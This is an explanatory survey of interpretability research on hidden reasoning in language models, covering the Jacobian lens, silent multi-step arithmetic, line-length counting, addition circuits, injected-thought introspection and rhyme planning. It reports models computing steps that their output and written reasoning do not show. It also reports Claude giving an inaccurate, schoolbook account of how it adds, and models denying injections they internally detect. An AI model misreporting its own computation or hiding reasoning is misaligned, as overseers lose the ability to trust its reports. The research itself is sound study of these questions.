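Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a question that requires identifying Mars and then giving its colour. (They number layers by percentage of the model's depth, as this section does.) The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and hardly showed "Mars". Its training rewards it for guessing the answer early, so it is poorly suited to finding the middle step.

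Across six kinds of prompt with a known middle step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than the two other lenses, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. Its advantage was larger in interventions, where removing its direction for the middle step disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, but this isn't a defect because it is meant to find things the model isn't about to output.

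### Which part of a state counts as J-space

There are more tokens than numbers in a hidden state, so a weighted sum of J-lens vectors can typically reproduce any state. The existence of such a sum therefore doesn't show that a state is verbal. To make the test meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all states that can be built this way. The J-space component of a real state is the closest point in that set, which the researchers find approximately with a search algorithm. The remainder is the non-J-space component.

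The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and it varies between experiments. It comes from a measurement of how many vectors are active at once.

### Replacing the spider with an ant

To test whether the model uses "spider" to get to "8", the researchers apply the swap of two word directions described earlier, with another animal as the second word. If the J-lens vectors for the two words stand side by side in a matrix V, the swap changes a state h as follows:

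c = V†h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V† is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the amounts of the two words in h, and σ swaps them. A toy state with three numbers shows why the pseudoinverse is needed. Let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state be (3.3, 0.4, 2). The state is 3 parts "spider" and 0.5 parts "ant", plus a remainder of (0, 0, 2). After the swap, it is 0.5 parts "spider" and 3 parts "ant" plus the same remainder, or (2.3, 2.4, 2). Projecting the original state onto "ant" would have given 2.3 instead of 0.5, because the two vectors overlap and part of the "spider" component would have been counted as "ant".

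Swapping "spider" and "ant" in Claude's internal state at every position of the prompt changed its top answer from "8" to "6". An ant has six legs, so this is the change we would expect if the model looks up the number of legs for whatever animal the state contains. Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". The same kind of swap can change a rhyme that a model has planned.

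Gurnee and colleagues then took 50 two-step factual prompts and replaced the middle step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Two results suggest that the swap doesn't plant the new answer directly, as it could if the vector for "spider" already included a bit of "8" and the vector for "ant" a bit of "6". If the swap planted the answer, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network. The researchers also used the same edit to exchange "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. The model gave the right answer for China to each question, which a single planted answer could not explain.

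In a larger set of these tests, covering countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none with number words. Swaps mostly failed where the J-lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so the model may hold those concepts in a form that the lens doesn't capture, or may carry out this step elsewhere.

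### Splitting the spider in two

The way J-lens vectors are chosen doesn't explain the answer "6". They are chosen for their effect on the output, so one might expect changing them to change the output, but the vector for "ant" was chosen because it makes the model say "ant", not "6". Other directions in the hidden state might carry the middle step just as well.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the middle step without using the lens. For each of 90 two-step prompts, they collected other prompts that implied the same unspoken concept through different clues and asked different things about it. They averaged the hidden states from these prompts and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the vector into its J-space component, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

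| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small J-space component did as well as the J-lens vectors, and the much larger remainder did less than half as well. The remainder's 28% could arise because later layers detect the new concept after the edit and write it into the J-space. Blocking this removed most of the effect (last row), so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder works mainly through the J-space.

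However, the block also keeps the original concept in place, so one part of the state contains "spider" and the other contains "ant". The 6% shows that the J-space usually outweighs the remainder when the two conflict. It's weaker evidence about what the remainder would do without that conflict.

Removal experiments support the same conclusion. At every position, the researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens directions, except any that corresponded to one of the model's ten most likely next tokens. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the two-step questions correctly, but it answered almost none correctly when the deletion covered the widest range of layers. Most predictions in ordinary text changed much less, and some kinds of task barely depend on the J-space.

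### From 21 to 42 to 49

Some questions need more than one middle step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly. The sum in brackets is 21, doubling it gives 42, and adding 7 gives 49. They recorded how highly the J-lens ranked each of these numbers at the last position of the prompt.

None of the three numbers, 21, 42 and 49, ranked highly in the first third of the network. They then rose together for a while, perhaps only because the model was preparing to process numbers, and separated at around layer 71. The lens ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. So the model seems to carry out the steps of the calculation in the right order within a single forward pass, without writing any of them down.

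The arithmetic result needed its own causal test because a ranking shows only what can be read from a state, and no swap of number words had worked at normal strength in the earlier experiment. The researchers replaced hidden states at different depths and found that each number mattered for the answer in the same layers where it had appeared in the lens. This supports the order of the steps, but it doesn't show whether the later layers read the number from its J-lens vector or from some other part of the state.

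Models may not follow this sequence on other questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the hypothesis that models answer multi-step questions with a circuit that handles each step in turn in successive layers, and looks for a probabilistic explanation instead. The order found also depends partly on the method used to read the layers. On the question about Mars, the tuned lens puts the answer before the middle step and the J-lens puts it after, in the same model and on the same text. A finding that the answer comes first could therefore be due to the model or the decoder.

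### Twenty-five vectors, far fewer thoughts

To measure how much the J-space contains at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt hidden states from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until another helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25 vectors. These explained at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what equally many random directions could, so most of what the states contain lies outside the J-space.

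Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words tend to be active together. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already gave "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". To estimate the number of ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were among the lens's top 25 tokens. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in at least one layer, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few, including words still to come, so the model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the list. When the list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour.

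The limit applies to what the J-space holds at one position while the model processes that position. It doesn't limit what the model can retrieve from a text, because the model can still look up earlier words through attention.

The lens produces meaningful lists only between about layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers the lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they become predictions of the next token. Within this range, the same concept often stays near the top of the lists over many neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic or a task.

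These boundaries could be artefacts of the lens, since the average Jacobian spans the largest distance for the earliest layers. To check this without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in various proportions and put the blend into sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then compared the resulting hidden state with the states for each country alone. In early layers, the state was also a blend, in roughly the same proportions. From about layer 38, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. The model's processing therefore does change around that layer, though the lens may still miss something in earlier layers.

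### Reasoning without written steps

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Without one, the model has to do every step within its layers. Opus 4.5 did three arithmetic steps this way, but the first result appeared at layer 71 and the last near the top, so a much longer sequence of such steps would run out of layers.

The two-step questions above are easy for current models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) set a harder test by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so the question and its answer could not have appeared together in the training data. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the middle step, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

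A transformer may fail to combine two facts it knows because of where it stores them. A later step can use an earlier step's result only in layers above the one where that result appears. If the model stores the second fact in lower layers, it can't connect the two in one pass. Common facts may be available in more layers than facts the model learned in a short round of extra training. *Layer-Order Inversion* separately analyzes cases where models answer each step correctly but get the combined question wrong.

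Models can also reason about one thing while writing another. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher layers, and then the next piece of the word at the last layers. Neither the copied sentence nor the next-token probabilities show any of this arithmetic.

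A follow-up experiment gave the model two silent tasks while it copied a sentence. When the tasks were to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, the model managed both, and the two topics often appeared at the same position. When it had to think about citrus fruits while solving the arithmetic problem, the two tasks rarely appeared together. At positions where one was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, against 29% in a comparison based on separate prompts. The correct number still appeared at some position in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only silent task. The model can therefore calculate silently alongside other work, but less reliably.

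Writing the steps down makes the model depend less on its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by deleting J-space content while the model solved school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. The deletion did substantially less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. Presumably the text then stores results that the hidden states would otherwise have to carry. A written chain of thought can therefore help the model reach its answer, though this doesn't show that the text records everything the model computed.

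### What a list of single words leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many concepts take several tokens to write. If the middle step of a question is photosynthesis, the J-lens can at best show the fragment "phot". Swaps also fail more often for such words.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a second tool, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that broke off just before the word would come. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all other words and corrected for directions in which states vary a lot anyway. When they replaced the resulting "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector while the model was answering a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German".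 Swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first fragments had not worked. But the template lens is built from contexts in which a word is about to come, and it has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the final answer.

Even if the lens had a word for every concept, its lists wouldn't show how the concepts relate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" would look the same whether the text mentioned a spider's eight legs or eight spiders and somebody's legs. The model presumably represents such relations somehow, since it answers the question. The researchers also can't make sense of some lists, and can't tell whether these are noise or contain something the lens has no word for.

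The averaging also makes the lens miss some directions. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, the effects cancel out and the lens doesn't detect it, even though it affects the word's likelihood in every context. According to a more general theory that Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) develop in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, the lens favours "coherent" features, which behave like the directions in which a small disturbance grows most as it passes through a system. When they trained models on tasks where they could adjust a feature's coherence, the lens's response changed as the theory predicted.

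That is a plainer account of the J-space than the one in the Anthropic paper's title. "Global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that J-space content has a similar function in Claude, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Ostrow and colleagues are agnostic about the workspace, and neither their explanation of why the lens gets its results nor the spider experiment depends on it. The experiment requires only a direction for "spider" that later layers use.

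### Checks from outside Anthropic

Anthropic invited comments from several outside experts, including two who developed the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of Gurnee's co-authors, while Gurnee's paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. These exchanges were closer to peer review than to a replication.

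*JLence*, a software project, reimplemented the lens and its experiments from the written description and ran them on a Mac, using open Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In its checks, the computed Jacobians matched the effects of making small changes to the states to within 1% or 2%. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

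Such projects can confirm that the calculation is sound and that anyone can run it, but not the swap rates of 54% and 70%, which come from Claude models whose weights only Anthropic can inspect. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and leave open whether smaller ones have an equally rich J-space, a poorer one or none. A weak result on a model with 2 billion parameters therefore wouldn't refute their findings.

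## Counting characters and adding numbers: what a model computes but does not report

The Jacobian lens identifies words for some of the steps between a question and its answer, such as "spider" or "42", but most of what a hidden state contains lies outside the J-space. The model uses some of this other content in its computation. To continue an old email or a court ruling, a model has to break each line at about the width the document uses, so it must track the length of the current line. Tokens don't come with a character count, and nothing in the text marks the margin. Even a model with 70 million parameters learns to do this.

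### How Claude 3.5 Haiku fits words on a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out most of the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks. They took passages of prose and replaced the line breaks with new ones at a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

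In one of their examples, the line width is 50 characters. The current line ends in "called" and has 42 characters. The natural continuation is "aluminum" and a full stop. With the space before it, that would bring the line to 52 characters, so the right next token is a line break.

The model first estimates the count using certain attention heads in the first layer. In effect, these heads multiply the number of tokens since the previous line break by an average length of about four characters, and correct for tokens that are unusually long or short. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

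When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The model therefore does not store the count as an amount along one direction, even though a linear probe also recovers it almost perfectly.

The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve at each line break. Suppose, to simplify, that both curves were arcs of one circle, with count i at the angle i·δ and width w at the angle w·δ. An attention head matches a query with a key by taking their dot product. If the head's weights first turn the query by ε·δ, the result is

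cos((w − i − ε)·δ)

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored both numbers as amounts along one direction, the result would be proportional to i × w. That product just keeps growing as the line gets longer, so it has no peak to signal that the margin is near. The model uses several of these "boundary heads" with different offsets, because one head alone gives a similar signal with 5 characters left as with 17.

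In the last step, late in the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. The sum of the two vectors falls on one side of a flat boundary if the word fits and on the other if it doesn't. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, using only three dimensions. In the example, then, the model represents "aluminum" while outputting a line break.

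Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the six-dimensional subspace with other counts, the model changed its prediction of where the line would break. Deleting the subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

They could also disrupt the model's line-break prediction by changing its input. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend instead to the characters "@@" in records of code changes, where the useful text starts after that marker. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, even though the line was no longer than before. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that severely disrupted the prediction came mostly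 from code, and the disruption correlated with how much attention they drew away from the previous line break.

Some of the method is still unexplained, such as how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour and curve in open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller Pythia 410M. They report that size alone doesn't determine how well a model places line breaks.

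### Forty-six characters

The model encodes the count and uses it, but the text shows only where the lines end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the same task to find out when the model can put the count into words. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage with short lines and one of three instructions. They then repeated each run, swapping every J-lens number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties.

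| Instruction | Number words in the J-lens | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | line break at about the right column | the same line break |
| State the count | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

The last row is the most interesting because the lens shows more numbers there than when the model outputs a number, presumably because the model has to represent "forty-six" to find its first letter. The results were similar across eleven passages. Swapping number words had failed in the earlier trials, but asking explicitly about the count seems to make the numbers appear strongly enough in the lens for a swap to work.

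The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the lens finds no number words while the model wraps text, the swap has almost nothing to exchange and we would expect it to have no effect. The first row does show that the model can use the count without it being in the J-space. The researchers also didn't check whether Sonnet 4.5 stores the count on a curve as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, though that's a natural guess.

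Telling the model to count can make the count appear in the lens even when the model isn't asked to report it. When the researchers told the model to count the characters in each line silently, the lens at the end of a 40-character line gave "forty", along with near misses such as 39, 41 and 43. Parts of speech show a similar pattern. Given a passage that called for an adjective, the model respected the grammar and continued with "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the lens. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, the model again respected the grammar, and words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage.

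### A Spanish passage with a French label

A second experiment avoids the problem with the unchanged line break, because the relevant word is in the lens throughout. The model reads a Spanish passage that never names its language. "Spanish" appears in the lens about equally often whether the model then has to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question.

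The model then named the language as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text, even though the swapped label marked French as the expected language. The pattern held across eight passages.

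The model very likely continues in Spanish by drawing on the passage's Spanish words, which the swap left unchanged in its cache. But the same words were available when it had to name the language, and there it followed the altered label. The model evidently has two ways of using the fact that a text is Spanish, and only one of them depends on the word for the language.

The terms "encoded" and "used" don't capture this distinction. In both runs, the hidden state contained the label "Spanish" and the model used the language of the passage. But when the model wrote the continuation, the label had no visible effect.

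### Which tasks survive without the J-space

To test more than single examples, the researchers used the method from the earlier test with two-step questions to delete J-space content while Sonnet 4.5 did fourteen tasks. Twelve of the tasks fell into two groups.

| Effect of the deletion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at full strength | multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
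| Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the first group as "automatic" and the second as needing flexible reasoning. It also suggests that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. Under that definition, saying that a task survives the deletion because it is automatic is circular. The label also fits some of the results poorly. Exam questions survive but trivia questions don't, though both depend on recalling facts, and translation is in the second group even though it is hardly slow or deliberate for a large language model.

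The groups also differ in how the model has to answer. In every task it could still do after the deletion, it could choose from a few options or copy from the text in front of it, while in most of the tasks it failed, it had to produce the words itself. The deletion spared only words that were likely to come next, so it may also have removed words the model would need a little later in a translation or a poem. Some of the damage could therefore have little to do with reasoning. This explanation is less likely for the two-step questions, where swapping the middle step also produces the specific wrong answer the researchers predicted.

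In ordinary text, the model stayed fluent after the deletion but lost what it had inferred about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name in one passage and the historical setting of a quotation in another. Its continuations were plausible but would have suited many other texts.

The remaining two tasks used the same arithmetic word problems, one with written steps and one without. The deletion did much less harm when the model could write down its intermediate results.

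The researchers also deleted J-space content while the model described its own stream of consciousness. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 then used far less language about feeling and sensation, while disturbances of the same size elsewhere in the hidden state had little effect. Their use of this language also fell when they described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space evidently supports writing about anyone's experience, so the result doesn't show that the deletion removed whatever the model was describing in itself.

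### 36 + 59

Researchers can also check a model's account of itself against a circuit they have traced. Anthropic's interpretability researchers did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same work where they traced the model's steps from Dallas to Austin. When asked for 36 + 59, the model computes the answer, 95, through two parallel paths.

One path approximates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. It has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. It takes both paths to reach the answer, 95, which is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

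The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the traced circuit contains no carrying. The model's account is partly right, since one of the paths does combine the 6 with the 9. But the circuit estimates the sum and looks up its last digit in parallel, rather than following the sequence of steps the model described.

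A model's explanation of how it adds differs from its computation because it learns the two in different ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in its training text, but it learns to add because adjustments to its weights made correct sums more probable. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the computation. "How did you get that?" is often a request for a justification, and the schoolbook method is a good one, which a pupil who knows the answer by heart might also give. If the question is read that way, the reply is less of a mistake, but it still doesn't show how the model computes the sum.

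The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The sum of 9 and 9 ends in 8, so the feature's effect matches its label, at least in this case.

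Researchers traced the two paths in a "replacement model", which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes as substituting a more readable component for parts of the original network. The replacement only approximates the original and may miss some of what it does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes addition quite differently, though also without carrying the 1. They studied three mid-sized models and found that these represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for the two numbers into one for the sum. A dial with ten positions illustrates the idea, since turning it 6 steps from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5. Different models may well add in different ways, or the two research methods may reveal different aspects of one process.

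This fits the earlier J-lens result for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", where the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 but not the procedure the model used to add 4 and 17. A model may be able to report a result it has computed without having any information about how it computed it.

### Asking models about their own grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for self-knowledge in 21 open-weight models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one grammatical and the other not, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". For each pair they took two measurements. The direct one compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

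ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model a question, such as which sentence is better English, and comparing the log probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model could use its own knowledge of grammar to answer, the two measures should agree closely.

Models did well on both measures, but the agreement between them was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even high agreement wouldn't prove introspection, because two models trained on similar text will rate similar sentences highly, so one model's answers may predict the other's probabilities quite well. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage. How well model A's answers predicted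 model B's probabilities depended only on how similar A and B were, even when A and B were the same model.

This is a stricter test than most earlier ones. Binder and colleagues had found that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, but only after training for the task, and the models they compared differed in many other ways. However, the probability of a whole sentence is an odd thing to introspect on, because it is a product of many next-token probabilities and no single hidden state need contain it while the model answers a question about grammar. The result is evidence that models cannot generally consult whatever they know, but it does not settle whether they can report a state that is active when they are asked.

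### Noticing an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by creating such a state. He recorded a model's hidden states on text in capital letters, subtracted those on ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

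Lindsey counts a model's statement about its own state as introspection only if the statement is true, depends on that state, and isn't inferred from the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered the state before describing it. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" without having noticed anything. Asking first whether there is an unusual thought partly avoids this problem, because pushing the model towards "love" doesn't push it towards "yes". Lindsey admits that this is only indirect evidence that the model registered the state before describing it.

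Even with the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. In another test, which didn't ask about thoughts, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier states to decide whether the word was its own.

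The J-lens researchers adapted the injection test to compare the part of a concept vector inside the J-space with the rest of the vector. The part inside the J-space accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but injecting it made the model name the concept almost as often as injecting the J-lens vector itself. Injecting the much larger remainder rarely did. They measured this where the model fills in the name of the thought, so the result bears more on naming a concept than on noticing that something has changed.

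Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each model, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable responses and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control runs, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of responses and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. A model that could partly identify the concept should have produced related guesses.

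The effect depends heavily on the layer and the question. At many layers, the models answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald focused on layers where this didn't happen. Even at one of those, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They conclude that the models detect something, because the question about their own injection still got more yes answers than any of these, though the margin is much smaller than the perfect control runs suggest.

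The models also detect some injections without reporting them, so their denials are poor evidence that nothing was injected. In runs where the models denied noticing anything, the logit lens often showed the ratio of "yes" to "no" rising to 10 to 1,000 times its usual level in the middle layers before the late layers lowered it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues again found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be, so they attribute the ability largely to the training that follows next-token prediction. They also found features that promote "no" as the default answer, which an injection has to suppress before the model can say "yes".

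## Choosing the rhyme before writing the line: how far ahead models plan

A concept active in a model's hidden states may only reflect an instruction or something in the text. But if the concept is a word the model writes several tokens later, it could be part of a plan. Planning would be a little surprising in a system that outputs one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for plans, because the end of a line has to rhyme, and the earlier words can make that easy or nearly impossible.

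### The carrot and the rabbit

Anthropic gives the example of a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce such a line by writing words that fit the first line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, when none may make sense. Or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that ends with it.

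Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the two paths for 36 + 59, also examines this couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. Interventions of this kind had no effect at other positions, so the model seems to store its choice of rhyme at the line break.

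The intervention changed the wording before the last word as well as the last word itself, which suggests that the model was doing more than storing a rhyme for later use. In the original run, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". Without the "rabbit" features, the model used a transition that suited "habit".

The researchers also injected features for words they chose and had the model rewrite the whole line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude would have written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which has a different structure and leads up to "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One line written with "rabbit" injected ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that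 the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar test with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state disposes a model to say. The first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

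We would expect this if the model picks words that lead to its chosen ending. A simpler possibility is that the vector for "light" directly makes "morning" more likely because the two words often occur together, without the model working out how to reach the end of the line. We can't tell from the swap alone which explanation is right.

### Decoded, computed in advance, or planned

The claim that "the model knew the rhyme in advance" can mean that a future word is decodable from an earlier hidden state, that the model computed the word early and used the result later, or that the word influenced which tokens the model wrote before it. Only the third is planning in the ordinary sense, and it is the hardest to establish.

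Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give examples where some of these claims hold and others don't. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. If so, the model computed the word early, perhaps through pre-caching. But it could predict "is" without knowing the capital, so "Austin" probably didn't influence that prediction.

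Their definition of planning therefore requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later token or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the later token fits into. In the couplet about the carrot, the word "like" is evidence of backward planning.

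Much of the earlier research showed only that future tokens can be decoded. Pal and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 with Future Lens, which tests whether the token after next, as well as the next one, can be predicted from a single hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning, but some later researchers treated a successful probe as proof of planning.

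### "A" or "an"

The English indefinite article is about the smallest possible test of backward planning. A model has to write "an" before "apple" but "a" before "banana", so its choice of article depends on the sound of a word it hasn't written yet. The planned word comes right after the article, there are only two options, and anyone can check which is correct.

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". All the models were good at choosing "a", which is far more common in English. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters chose "a" every time. The 14-billion-parameter model also chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved with size.

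To find out how the models do this, the researchers used transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the computation of part of each layer using a few interpretable features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated article features that raised the probability of "an". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, the models did worse where "an" was correct but hardly changed where "a" was. Multiplying these features by five corrected many of the cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while multiplying random features didn't help. So the middle-sized models seem to have the mechanism, but when they fail, far fewer of the features for the planned word are active.

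As with "morning light", the result might arise only because the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the direction for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the planning features while keeping all other features fixed, so that the change could only affect the output directly. The benefit largely disappeared, which means that much of the effect passes through intermediate features.

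Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the next word will be "1". This helps answer another possible objection, that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and so has nothing to plan, because hardly anyone would call "is 1" a single word. Smaller models could often work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they had trouble using the answer before stating it.

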